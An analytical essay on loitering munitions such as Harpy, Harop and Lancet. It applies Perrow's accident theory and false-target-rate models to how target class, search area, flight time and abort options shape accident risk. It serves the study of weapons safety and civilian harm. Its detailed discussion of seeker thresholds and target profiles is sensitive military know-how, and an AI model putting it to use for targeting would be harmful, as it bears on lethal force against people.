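# Loitering munitions and accident risk: how target limits, search area, flight time and abort options change complexity and coupling

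## Loitering munitions and Perrow's accident chart

A loitering munition is a single-use flying weapon that can circle over an area, search for a target, then dive on it and explode. Journalists often call it a suicide drone or kamikaze drone. It falls between the cruise missile, which normally flies to a place its crew chose before launch, and the armed drone, which can search for hours but fires separate missiles and then returns home. Engineers first developed loitering munitions in the 1980s to attack air-defence radars. Radar crews had begun moving around and switching on only briefly, so attackers seldom knew in advance where a radar would be. A loitering munition was a fairly cheap weapon that could wait overhead until a radar started transmitting. Since the 2000s, manufacturers have built versions for many other jobs, some small enough to fit in a backpack. Well-known examples include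 Israel's Harpy and Harop and Russia's Lancet.

A loitering munition's search matters more to accident risk than its flight. A crew firing at a known target can consider that target and its surroundings beforehand, but a crew that sends a weapon to an area before a target has been found there must consider everything in the area that could be mistaken for one. Any weapon used in this second way is a search-and-strike weapon.

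People can limit a loitering munition through four settings: its target class (the kind of object it may attack, as its sensor and software define it), its search area, its loiter duration, and whether it keeps an abort option, meaning a way to call off the attack after launch. Each setting affects the odds of what the US Defense Department calls an unintended engagement. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes the department's definition, which covers any use of force that damages people or objects the human operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

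### Who picks the target

Loitering munitions differ in how much of the decision to attack they leave to people, and Scharre's three degrees of human control fit them well. Under semi-autonomous control, with a human "in the loop", the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. The crew typically watches video from the weapon's camera, picks out a vehicle or a gun, and orders the dive. Under supervised control, with a human "on the loop", the weapon selects a target and attacks unless a watching operator stops it. Under full autonomy, with the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects its target alone and nobody can intervene.

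These labels depend on the operator's role, not on how advanced the machine is. The Congressional Research Service (2026) makes this point about the official US definitions in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. A crude weapon that homes on any radar signal of the right type without supervision is fully autonomous, while a weapon with the best available image recognition is semi-autonomous if it needs an operator's approval to attack.

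Usage is still inconsistent. The directive's 2023 revision classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), so one category covers both weapons whose operator can veto a strike and weapons that select targets unsupervised. People routinely conflate the categories, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). A 2023 post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted that most manufacturers describe the release of force as a human decision, while some also hint that their weapons could attack without one. Weapons with an operator veto deserve their own category in accident analysis, because a supervising operator may still prevent a bad strike.

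Requiring human approval for an attack does not guarantee that the operator exercises judgement. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. According to Scharre, the battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the equipment that should have identified it as friendly performed badly. The battery still needed a human operator's approval to fire, but the operator accepted the software's classification and approved the shot. The degree of control therefore limits how much a crew can intervene, but a crew that trusts the system may intervene far less than it could.

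### Perrow's two axes

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after 1979, when he advised a presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. He published the theory in 1984 and extended it in a later edition of *Normal Accidents* (1999). Perrow accepted that most accidents have ordinary causes, such as a broken part or an avoidable mistake. He was interested in a rarer kind that comes from the way the parts of a system fit together, and he used two scales to identify the systems prone to it.

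Interactive complexity, the first scale, is how far parts of a system can interact in ways nobody planned or can readily see. At the other end of the scale are linear interactions, which follow an order that people expect or can at least follow. Perrow gives the example of a crane about to drop its load on a boiler. Nobody planned this, but the operator understands at once what will happen, so the interaction is not complex in Perrow's sense.

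Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, which summarizes his theory, lists eight characteristics of a complex system. Four of them apply readily to weapons.

A common-mode connection exists where one part or event affects several others, so that they fail together. Scharre gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant, which had backup generators in case it lost grid power and a wall to keep out floods. In 2011, an earthquake cut the grid power and caused a tsunami that overtopped the wall and disabled twelve of the thirteen generators. Weapons of the same type have a common-mode connection through their software, since a flaw in one round is likely to be present in all the others.

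Feedback loops carry the output of one stage back to an earlier one, as when a chemical plant reuses its waste heat. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in 2016, notes that operators may not realise a loop exists because they can only infer it. In war, the enemy helps create such loops by learning what a seeker responds to and changing what the seeker encounters on the next flight.

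Indirect information means that operators rely on gauges and screens rather than direct observation. The crew of a loitering munition sees the search area only through a camera and a radio link, and sometimes lacks even that. Limited understanding means that no one, including the designers, fully understands some process the system depends on. Scharre cites a study in which image-recognition networks labelled patterns resembling static as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence.

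Complexity in this sense has little to do with advanced technology. Perrow classed the building of F-16 fighters as linear, though far from simple, and universities as complex. He also stressed that complexity is a matter of degree. Even very complex systems consist mainly of planned and visible interactions. The most linear system still has one source of surprises, its environment, which acts on many parts at once. This source matters a good deal for loitering munitions because they are designed to search an environment.

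Coupling, the second scale, is how little time, slack or choice there is between one event and the next. A tightly coupled process cannot wait while somebody works out what has gone wrong. Its steps come in a fixed order, usually with only one route to the goal, and it has little slack in supplies, equipment or people. Its few substitutes must be designed in beforehand, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise. A loitering munition in its dive has nearly all of these features. It cannot pause, the impact follows the dive, and if the radio fails there is no other way to reach it. The same weapon is more loosely coupled while it is circling with fuel to spare.

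### The four quadrants

Perrow's chart sets the two scales at right angles, giving four quadrants. A dam is linear and tightly coupled. Engineers can readily understand a failure in one part, but they cannot keep it from bringing down other parts. A post office is linear and loosely coupled. Its work follows a clear sequence, and Nakamura and Kijima, restating the chart in *Method for Visualizing Risk Factors of System Failures*, note that there is plenty of time to recover when something goes wrong. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Unexpected interactions happen constantly (Perrow says that universities value them), but staff can find a stand-in for an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision. Nuclear plants are complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow expected them to have accidents that no amount of care would wholly prevent.

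Perrow's model case was the accident at Three Mile Island. In Scharre's account, which follows Perrow's, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed in their line, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators discovered the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes. In the meantime they followed their training, which made things worse, and over half the core melted. Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and thinks the staff would have dealt easily with any one alone.

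He called such events normal accidents, or system accidents, because small failures are inevitable and, in a complex system, some will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw and that neither the safeguards nor the staff are ready for. Loose coupling gives people time to work out what is happening, but when coupling is tight, the trouble spreads before they can. Adding safeguards helps less than one would hope, because each new device can interact with the other parts.

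Better management is also hard to achieve, because tight coupling requires quick decisions from the centre, where someone can survey the whole system, while complexity requires discretion among the people closest to the problem. Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for one organisation to provide both. In *Normal Accidents*, he called the resulting accidents "normal" because they are inherent in such systems, even if they are rare.

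### The weapon, its crew and the link

Whether a system counts as complex depends on where one draws its boundary. A loitering munition on its own is a small aircraft with a sensor, a computer and a warhead, and could pass for a simple machine. Accidents happen in a larger system made up of the weapon, the crew that launches it and perhaps watches it, and the link between them. Terrain, weather, civilians, friendly troops and the enemy make up the environment, which acts on all three. UNIDIR includes these surroundings in one "socio-technical system", which suits an inquiry into training or testing. The narrower boundary is more useful for comparing settings because it separates what a commander can fix in advance from what the weapon will encounter.

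If the seeker on such a system breaks and the weapon dives on a barn, the strike is a component failure rather than a normal accident, however bad the result. A single loitering munition, with its one warhead, would do far less harm than the accidents that worried Perrow, which could kill hundreds of people at once. His explanation of how accidents happen fits these weapons better than the scale he had in mind. The potential harm grows when many weapons of one type are in the air with the same flaw, and Scharre urges militaries to consider the damage they could do together before anyone corrects it. The outcomes he fears include mass fratricide and unintended escalation in a crisis.

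With the system fixed in this way, Perrow's axes turn into two questions that one can put to every setting:

- How many kinds of unplanned encounter does it allow, and can the crew see them?
- How much time and choice remain between a wrong selection and the impact?

The question about encounters is a proxy for complexity. It includes visibility because, as Perrow's crane example shows, an unplanned encounter is far less dangerous when someone is watching and understands it. If a civilian lorry happens to match the target class, a crew that has a clear picture and must approve the strike can withhold approval, while a crew with no picture won't know about the lorry until after the explosion.

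The question about time and choice is a proxy for coupling. It is close to what Scharre treats as a key element of risk in any autonomous system, the time between when the system starts to fail and when a person can correct it. He calls the steering wheel in a self-driving car "merely the illusion of control" when the car is moving at motorway speed in dense traffic and the driver is inattentive. A person needs enough time to notice the error, understand it and act, and must still have a way to intervene, such as refusing approval or breaking off the dive.

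Neither axis of Perrow's chart has units. Nakamura and Kijima point out that Perrow placed his systems by subjective judgement. Sammarco's 2005 mine-safety study, *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, repeats an earlier critic's complaint that the theory has no criteria for measuring complexity or coupling. Scoring a weapon seven out of ten for coupling would therefore be pointless, but one can often tell whether changing a setting would increase or reduce its complexity or coupling.

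Perrow reasoned the same way about air traffic control, which became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) find him too pessimistic overall but explain how the decoupling works. Designers divided the airspace into sectors that do not interact and tightly controlled each handover, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it affects safety. Much of this was done with limits on space and time. A commander who sets a search area and a loiter duration uses broadly similar limits, but some of the people in that area are trying to defeat the weapon.

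Perrow's chart includes military early warning and nuclear weapons accidents, but not loitering munitions. UNIDIR thinks autonomous weapons are likely to be highly complex and very tightly coupled, and Scharre applies Perrow's theory to them at length. Neither plots the separate effects of target limits, search area, flight time and abort options on the chart. Plotting them relies largely on inference from Perrow's marks and Scharre's account of control, and someone who accepts both could still dispute where a particular setting moves the weapon.

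## How Harpy, Harop and Lancet search, select and strike

Harpy, Harop and Lancet differ in who or what chooses the target. Harpy's software chooses it alone. Harop's operator chooses it while watching live video, and Lancet's ground crew normally chooses it using images from a second drone. These differences largely determine how much the crew can see of an unplanned encounter and whether anyone can still stop the attack.

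Most public knowledge of these weapons comes from the companies that sell them. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, compiled entries on 24 weapons from brochures, defence ministries, press reports and social media, and they warn that they have neither used the weapons nor watched a test. Sources like these describe how an engagement should go, which may differ from what crews do in the field.

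### Harpy

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. The crew makes nearly all its decisions before launch. It chooses an area where it expects enemy radars, a route to that area, and the radio frequencies the weapon should look for. The crew doesn't need to know where any particular radar is, and IAI advertises this.

The crew launches Harpy from a canister on a truck or ship. The onboard computer then flies it to the loitering area, using the programmed route or GPS coordinates, and it circles there. Harpy's seeker is a radio receiver, and it has no camera. The software compares the radar signals it receives with the frequencies set before launch. When it finds a match, the weapon can home in on the transmitter and dive without anyone's approval. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, quote a later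 book in which Scharre explains that a person decides to destroy any enemy radars within a general area and period, and Harpy selects the specific radar. If the seeker checks only frequency, the crew must decide, when it draws the area, whether a radar there is likely to be an enemy one.

If the radar stops transmitting during the attack, Harpy breaks off and goes back to circling. IAI lists this as an abort function, but only the radar's crew can trigger it, by switching the radar off. In Perrow's terms, the attack has some slack, but the launching crew can't use it.

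IAI developed an add-on data link for Harpy around 2000 so that operators could designate targets remotely, and Bode and Watts stress that public sources cannot show when armies use the weapon autonomously. IAI's 2025 sales brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, still calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". According to Military Periscope's *Harpy lethal UAV*, a crew can send several Harpys to cover one target area, each operating on its own. Any flaw in how the seeker sorts signals would then be present in all of them at once.

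### Harpy NG

The clearest account of what Harpy does when no radar transmits is for its successor, Harpy NG, which IAI unveiled at the Singapore Airshow in 2016. Operators can program several attack scenarios in advance, according to Ynetnews' report from the launch, *The missile that looks like a UAV*. If the primary target is absent, the weapon either flies on to a secondary target and explodes there or crashes in a predetermined area. Watts and Bode record this option for Harpy NG but nothing comparable for the original Harpy.

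These fallbacks are the kind of substitute that Perrow said designers must build in beforehand. If a search fails, sending the weapon to a crash area is fairly harmless. A secondary target is riskier because the crew picked it before launch and the weapon may turn to it many hours later, when the surroundings may have changed.

The Harpy NG redesign also widened several settings at once. IAI and AIN (2016), an aviation trade publication, describe the same two changes. The first was a seeker that also covers much lower radio frequencies. Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* says this was needed because modern target-acquisition and fire-control radars had moved down into those bands. Fandom's *IAI Harpy NG*, a weak source because it is a volunteer-written wiki, puts the old coverage at 2–18 GHz and the new at 0.8–18 GHz. On those figures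 the band grew by only 1.2 GHz, but the number of other transmitters operating in the added part matters more than its width.

The second change put the seeker into the larger airframe of the Harop, which increased range, altitude and loiter time. Sources disagree on the loiter time. Ynetnews gave the Harpy NG about nine hours in the air, 40% more than the previous model, which implies roughly 6.4 hours for the original. Watts and Bode, citing IAI's website, list nine hours for the original Harpy. Defense Update gave the NG a loitering time of about six hours. Part of the disagreement may arise because some sources count the whole flight and others count only the time over the target area. IAI also files its current brochure under the name Harpy NG but calls the weapon "HARPY" throughout, so the nine hours now cited for "Harpy" may well be the NG's figure.

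By the Ynetnews figures, flight time increased by about 2.6 hours. At the NG's reported average speed of 120 km/h, that adds roughly 310 km of flying to each mission. The receiver also covers more kinds of radar. The increases in target types, range and flight time each add to the unplanned situations the weapon might meet. The published descriptions mention no corresponding change in the crew's role. The extra hours do little to loosen the coupling, because a crew that cannot see what the seeker has found or call the weapon back cannot use them.

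### Harop

Harop grew out of Harpy in the late 1990s, and some writers call it Harpy 2. It can use similar canisters and control stations, but it carries daylight and infrared cameras and a two-way data link. IAI first showed it publicly in 2009.

Like a Harpy crew, a Harop crew programs a "holding area" before launch. The weapon flies there by itself and circles, though an operator in what IAI calls a mission control shelter can change its route on the way. To attack, the operator sends one of the circling Harops to the target area and selects a target on the video from its camera. Once the operator has selected a target, the software tracks it and dives the weapon onto it. The operator can still break off the attack and try again with the same weapon. IAI (2025) advertises human control from a distance and an abort option, and says that this avoids collateral damage.

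Bode and Watts count four points at which the operator can exercise control:

- choosing the area
- redirecting the flight
- inspecting and approving the target
- waving off the attack

A Harpy crew, at least without the data link, has only the first. Harop also differs from the Patriot battery of 2003, whose operator approved a classification the software had already made. According to IAI, Harop's operator finds the target in the picture, so there is less of a software classification to defer to. The operator can still misread the picture.

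Some analysts say Harop can find and attack radars without human intervention by homing on their signals. Watts and Bode repeat these descriptions but list only cameras among Harop's sensors. Either some Harops also carry a radar seeker, or the analysts have mistakenly attributed Harpy's radar homing to Harop. IAI itself consistently says that an operator is in charge of the attack.

Harop's camera allowed a much broader range of targets. IAI now lists unmanned surface vessels, command posts, supply depots and tanks alongside air defences. Harpy's target must be transmitting to be found, whereas a supply depot looks much like other buildings with lorries outside. More kinds of mistake are therefore possible with Harop than with Harpy, but a person has a chance to catch them.

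That chance depends on the satellite link. FlightGlobal reported that it lets the operator select targets throughout a six-hour flight, while Watts and Bode, again citing IAI, give a flight time of nine hours. If the operator finds nothing, the weapon can presumably keep circling until its fuel runs low. Neither IAI's descriptions nor the catalogue explains what happens to it after that.

### Lancet

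Lancet is a smaller weapon from ZALA Aero, a Russian company linked to the Kalashnikov group. The Lancet-3 version appeared in 2019, weighs 12 kg and carries a 3 kg warhead. Another aircraft usually does most of the searching.

Kateryna Bondar reconstructs Lancet's targeting sequence in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in April 2026. A reconnaissance drone spots possible targets and sends video to a ground control station. The target is chosen and its coordinates are worked out at the station, which sends the coordinates and selected images to the Lancet before launch or before the final approach. Watts and Bode write that Lancet can also receive targeting information from the Orlan-10, a widely used Russian surveillance drone.

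The crew launches Lancet from a rail catapult. It can fly to programmed GPS coordinates, under an operator's control, or with a combination of the two. Near the target, the operator looks for it in the live video and steers towards it. If the target has gone, the operator can search nearby, but not for long, since the standard Lancet-3 flies for about 40 minutes in total. Watts and Bode list no abort function and do not say what happens to a Lancet that finds no target. An operator who is still steering can presumably turn away.

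When used this way, Lancet does little searching, because the crew sends it to a target that someone has already found. Operators have two chances to notice civilians near the target, first in the reconnaissance video and then in the video from Lancet itself. But the reconnaissance video becomes outdated while Lancet flies to the target.

Evidence from the war supports a narrower claim about the Lancet's autonomy than ZALA's marketing, which describes a weapon that can locate and strike a target on its own. The most specific testimony that CSIS found is from an interview with a Lancet operator, who said that he can switch on a function called "Ira" in the last phase of an attack. He said it "takes over and does the job", refining the guidance so that the weapon hits precisely, even against fast-moving armoured vehicles. By then the operator has chosen the target, and he also chooses whether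 to use Ira.

CSIS traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA uses on its civilian drones to detect fires, floods and faults in energy installations from live video. Bondar infers from this that the military and civilian systems share an architecture. If so, the company has onboard software that can detect and classify objects, not just keep a chosen one in the centre of the frame. But a matching name is weak evidence of what software a Lancet runs, and the operator described only help with the final approach.

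Even that help is uncertain in the best-known case. ZALA recently reported that Lancets had hit fast-moving targets, including a Ukrainian Magura V7 sea drone. Bondar took the reported upgrades as a sign that Lancet was moving towards supervised autonomy, then asked Ukrainian technical specialists about the sea-drone strike. They doubted that the final approach was autonomous, because the manoeuvres in the footage looked to them like a person steering and were hard to reconcile with an onboard algorithm. Video of a flight path is indirect evidence, and the specialists belong to one side of the war, although the usual temptation is to credit an enemy with advanced weapons.

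Ukraine's military intelligence directorate took a similar position in March 2026. According to ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026), the directorate said that an operator guides Lancet in real time, but that Russia is "attempting to implement elements of autonomous targeting" with artificial-intelligence modules, particularly ones based on Nvidia's Jetson computers. The directorate has catalogued the electronic parts of Lancet and a related weapon, Scalpel, so it is well placed to know what hardware they contain, but the hardware alone does not show what the software does.

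According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russia first used drones with machine vision in mid to late 2023, starting with the Lancet-3. The institute found that such drones could keep homing on a target after losing contact with the operator but could not tell targets apart on their own. CSIS reserves the term "fully autonomous" for a different Russian drone, the V2U.

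Lancet is therefore close to Harop in who selects the target. Ira would matter mainly for coupling, because once the software is flying the last stretch, any correction depends on whether the operator can take back control, which his account leaves open.

### The four settings side by side

In the table below, "maker" marks figures and features that come only from the manufacturer, even if journalists or Watts and Bode repeat them.

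| Weapon | Target class | Search area | Loiter duration | Abort option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radars transmitting on preset frequencies (Watts and Bode) | Area programmed before launch; range 200 km, maker (Watts and Bode) | 9 hours, maker (Watts and Bode); about 6.4 hours implied by Ynetnews, maker | Automatic if the radar switches off, maker; none listed for the crew (Watts and Bode) |
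| Harpy NG | As Harpy, plus radars on lower frequencies, maker (IAI) | Assigned area (Defense Update); longer range than Harpy, maker (IAI) | About 9 hours in the air, maker (Ynetnews); about 6 hours' loitering (Defense Update) | None listed for the crew; preset secondary target or crash area if the primary is absent (Ynetnews) |
| Harop | Operator's choice, including air defences, tanks, command posts, depots and unmanned vessels, maker (IAI) | Programmed holding area, then wherever the operator directs it; range 200 km, maker (Watts and Bode) | 9 hours, maker (Watts and Bode); 6 hours (FlightGlobal) | Operator can abort and attack again, maker (Watts and Bode) |
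| Lancet-3 | Operator's choice; has hit armour, artillery, air defences and radars (Watts and Bode) | Usually a location supplied by a reconnaissance drone (CSIS); range 40 km (Watts and Bode) | 40 minutes, maker; 60 minutes reported for the upgraded Lancet-3M (Watts and Bode) | None listed (Watts and Bode) |

The catalogue lists Harpy's 200 km figure simply as "range", while Bode and Watts call it a communication range. If the nine-hour endurance is right, the figure cannot be the fuel limit, because the weapon would cover about 1,080 km at 120 km/h. It is also not the size of the search area, which the crew sets for each mission.

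Lancet's 40 km range looks out of date. In March 2026, Lancet debris was found in Kyiv, which is more than 200 km from the nearest Russian territory, according to the Conflict Intelligence Team (2026), a group that monitors the war. Ukrainian intelligence thought the debris might have come from an upgraded weapon. Launch from a larger aircraft would also explain the distance, and Bode and Watts describe several other loitering munitions that crews can launch that way.

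### What Bode and Watts found in 2023

Most of the 24 weapons in Bode and Watts's study came, like Harop, with the promise that an operator would approve each attack. At least 16 states had acquired weapons in the sample by the time the study was published. Manufacturers or other sources said a majority had an abort function, and all 24 appeared to have some automated navigation.

In the study's other main finding, Bode and Watts wrote that these weapons "appear to have a latent capability" to find, choose and attack a target without human intervention after launch, but that they could not tell whether anyone used it. People often summarise this more strongly, as showing that many of the weapons could do without the operator. In the study's more detailed evidence, makers or other sources described some form of target or object recognition software for at least eight weapons, a third of the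 sample. Neither Harpy nor Lancet-3 is among the eight, though Harpy plainly can select a target by its radio signal and ZALA makes bold claims for Lancet. A third is a substantial share, but the catalogue cannot establish a latent capability across the whole group.

Manufacturers use the word "autonomous" too loosely, which is part of the difficulty. Bode and Watts quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who observed that the autonomy they offer often means the weapon corrects its flight toward a target that a person has identified. The Lancet operator's description of the Ira function fits that observation well.

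Manufacturers also change their descriptions to suit the audience. In 2018 the Turkish company STM promoted its Kargu-2, a small loitering munition with four rotors, as an autonomous attack drone. In 2021 a United Nations panel called it an autonomous weapon in a report on the war in Libya, and this drew considerable publicity. In later material, STM says that the operator fully performs the strike. Bode and Watts concluded that STM had most likely changed only its language, not the technology.

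In a post for the ICRC blog, they also described how the range of targets for these weapons had widened, from the radars hunted by early systems such as Harpy to the many types of object that Lancet-3 can hit, some of them not military by nature. Fourteen of the 24 weapons could carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people. In 2023, the safeguard for most of this wider range of targets was the operator's approval, but a weapon with onboard recognition software may need little more than a change of settings to attack without it. For a 50 kg weapon with both cameras and a radar seeker, IAI already openly offers operator control or, "as an option", fully autonomous operation.

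## Restricting what the weapon may attack

A weapon that searches alone can identify targets only from its sensor readings, so its designers have to turn a description such as "tank" into a test of those readings. The weapon attacks anything that passes the test. Harpy checks radar signals against a list of frequencies. Other weapons compare an object's shape or heat with a stored pattern, or use software trained on thousands of pictures.

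*Target profiles* (2020), a discussion paper by Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons, calls such a test a target profile and stresses that it only approximates what people intended. Landmines are the simplest case. Designers intend an anti-personnel mine for enemy soldiers, but its test may be only a weight above 10 kg, which a child or a sheep also meets. An anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kg has a narrower test, because fewer things press that hard.

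The paper also describes a hypothetical weapon that homes on engine heat. If a commander sends it to destroy armoured vehicles in an area with civilian traffic, the civilian vehicles also meet its criterion for attack. A commander who knows only that the weapon did well in trials against armour may not realise this, so trials also need to establish what else would trigger an attack. The ICRC (2026) points out that even with good trials, the user of an autonomous weapon can't determine in advance who or what it will strike.

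A crew can read a list of frequencies, but software trained on pictures may rely on features nobody chose. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describe a program meant to distinguish huskies from wolves that had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. Moyes (2019) suggests prohibiting weapons too complex for anyone to control meaningfully, which could include weapons with machine-learned target profiles if commanders don't know what triggers an attack. A target class can therefore sound narrow even when the software's test for it is broad or unknown.

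### The confusion matrix

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, set out a way to count a weapon's mistakes. He taught at the US Air Force's graduate school, and his starting point was a table called a confusion matrix. Its columns show what the weapon encountered and its rows show what the software declared it to be. Here is one with invented numbers for a weapon that hunts tanks:

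| | Encounters a tank | Encounters a false target |
|---|---|---|
| Declares "tank" and attacks | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Declares "not a tank" and flies on | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Each column adds up to 1 because the software must assign every object to a category. This weapon recognises four tanks in five and wrongly attacks one false target in ten. Suppose it searches 20 square kilometres containing two tanks and 40 false targets, such as tractors and lorries. If it could keep flying and only report what it found, it would on average report 1.6 real tanks and four false ones, so about 71% of the objects it reported as tanks would be something else.

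American Patriot batteries faced a far more lopsided version of this problem in Iraq in 2003. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon task force that counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of combat. The task force put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, software that mistook one friendly aircraft in a thousand for a missile would raise about four false alarms for every real missile.

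### The false target attack rate

Jacques combined the matrix with the density of false targets to get one number, the false target attack rate, written α. Let η be the average number of false targets per square kilometre. A weapon that searches one square kilometre will meet η of them on average, and it attacks each with the probability in the top right of the matrix, written P(attack | false target), where the bar means "given". The expected number of false target attacks per square kilometre is therefore:

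α = η × P(attack | false target)

In the tank example, 40 false targets in 20 square kilometres give an η of 2 per square kilometre, so α is 2 × 0.10 = 0.2, or one false target attack for every five square kilometres. A real loitering munition has one warhead and would make only the first of these attacks. Jacques defines α as the rate at which the seeker would mistake false targets for real ones if the weapon kept searching and never attacked.

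The formula separates the probability that the weapon attacks a false target it encounters from the density of false targets in the search area. Jacques writes that α will be much lower for a weapon looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for one looking for a command van around a highway intersection. His comparison changes the target as well as the place, and a Scud launcher is much more distinctive than a van. But the place matters even if P(attack | false target) stays at 0.10. A desert with one false target per 20 square kilometres then gives an α of 0.005, while a road junction with five per square kilometre gives 0.5, a hundred times as much.

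A manufacturer therefore can't give a single α for its weapon. Engineers can measure the matrix by carrying the seeker over test objects, but they need to know the area to estimate the density. Jacques reports that earlier analyses found α to be the most critical factor in whether this kind of weapon succeeds.

### Adding a second class

When a weapon may attack several classes of target, Jacques's fuller formula adds up the chances that each kind of false target will be mistaken for each permitted class. The invented figures below show the effect of adding truck-mounted rocket launchers to the permitted targets of a weapon that previously attacked only tanks.

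| False target | Number per km² | Chance of passing as a tank | Chance of passing as a launcher | Share of α, tanks only | Share of α, both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Civilian lorry | 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Other clutter | 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| **Total α** | | | | **0.05** | **0.27** |

Doubling the permitted list makes α more than five times as high, because lorries are common and look far more like launchers than tanks. The increase depends on what the new class looks like and how many similar objects are in the area. Kayser and Pletsch warn that some modern weapons carry a database of target types, and that a user who doesn't restrict it may be unable to predict what an attack will do.

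Widening the permitted class can also make α misleadingly low. Jacques counts an attack on any permitted type as valid, even if the software has mistaken one permitted type for another. If the permitted class became "all vehicles", civilian lorries would no longer count as false targets and α would fall, even though the weapon destroyed more of them than before. For α to be useful in assessing accidents, everything outside the class the commander meant has to count as a false target, however the software defines the class.

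Several identical weapons are also likely to repeat each other's mistakes. Jacques gives an example with three kinds of false target, which pass the test 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, for an average of 10%. Once one weapon has mistaken an object for a target, the chance that a second will too rises to 14.5%, because the object probably belongs to a kind that passes easily. This is a common-mode connection in Perrow's sense. It also makes it less effective to require a second weapon to confirm a target before the first attacks. If their errors were independent, both weapons would accept a false target about 1% of the time. On Jacques's figures they do so 1.45% of the time, which is nearly half as often again but still much better than 10%.

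### How sure the weapon must be

Recognition software typically scores how closely an object matches a target type, and the weapon attacks only if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold reduces false target attacks but increases missed targets. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, calculated this trade-off for a search area containing one target and an average of 25 false targets. They compared the threshold that gives the best chance of attacking the target with one that limits the chance of a false target attack to 20%.

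| Outcome | Best chance of attacking the target | False target attacks capped at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the target on reaching it | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| Attacks the target | 53.5% | 48.3% |
| Attacks a false target | 31.8% | 20.0% |
| Attacks nothing | 14.7% | 31.7% |

The cap reduces successful attacks by about five percentage points and false ones by nearly twelve. Its main drawback is that the weapon finds nothing to attack more than twice as often. A threshold looser than the one in the middle column would lead to fewer successful attacks and more false ones, because the weapon would too often use its only warhead on a false target before it reached the real one. Tightening the threshold to that level therefore makes the weapon both more cautious and more likely to hit its target.

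Greater caution makes the weapon miss more targets, but each miss matters less when there are many targets. In another example, with an average of five real targets among 50 false ones, a 10% cap meant the weapon recognised only 29% of the real targets it met. It still attacked a real target 71% of the time, compared with 79% without the cap.

The exact percentages deserve little weight, because Kish and colleagues used one assumed curve for the sensor's performance in all their examples. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, a master's thesis that extended their work, reports two checks on the theory, one in a computer simulation and one with a remote-controlled car whose camera looked for coloured shapes. These checks support the direction of the exchange but are little evidence of how any real seeker would perform in a war.

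The number of false targets is usually a guess as well. Rosario advises planners to guess high, because the resulting threshold will still keep false target attacks below the chosen limit if there are fewer false targets than they guessed. He also notes that a false target might be a hospital. The calculation counts a strike on a hospital the same as one on a rock, so a commander has to allow for the difference when choosing the limit.

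The law doesn't set a numerical threshold either. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares national military manuals. Norway's allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". In the table above, 63% of the attacks made without a cap and 71% of those made with one hit the real target. Both figures would meet Norway's standard, but neither seems to amount to reasonable certainty. The invented tank hunter would fail both standards, because 71% of its declarations were wrong.

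### Radars, armour, ordinary vehicles and people

Radars are the easiest of these classes to define by what a sensor detects. Kayser and Pletsch think a narrow profile, such as an air-defence radar's signal, may be less concerning than a broad one, such as weight. But the class is only as narrow as its list of signals, and IAI advertises the "wide RF [radio-frequency] coverage" of Harpy's seeker.

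Armoured vehicles have distinctive shapes, and civilians seldom drive them. A weapon that identifies them by shape should therefore mistake few civilian vehicles for targets, although one that relies on engine heat may mistake many. Neither method can tell which side a vehicle belongs to. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank, so a weapon that recognised T-72s perfectly could still attack its own side.

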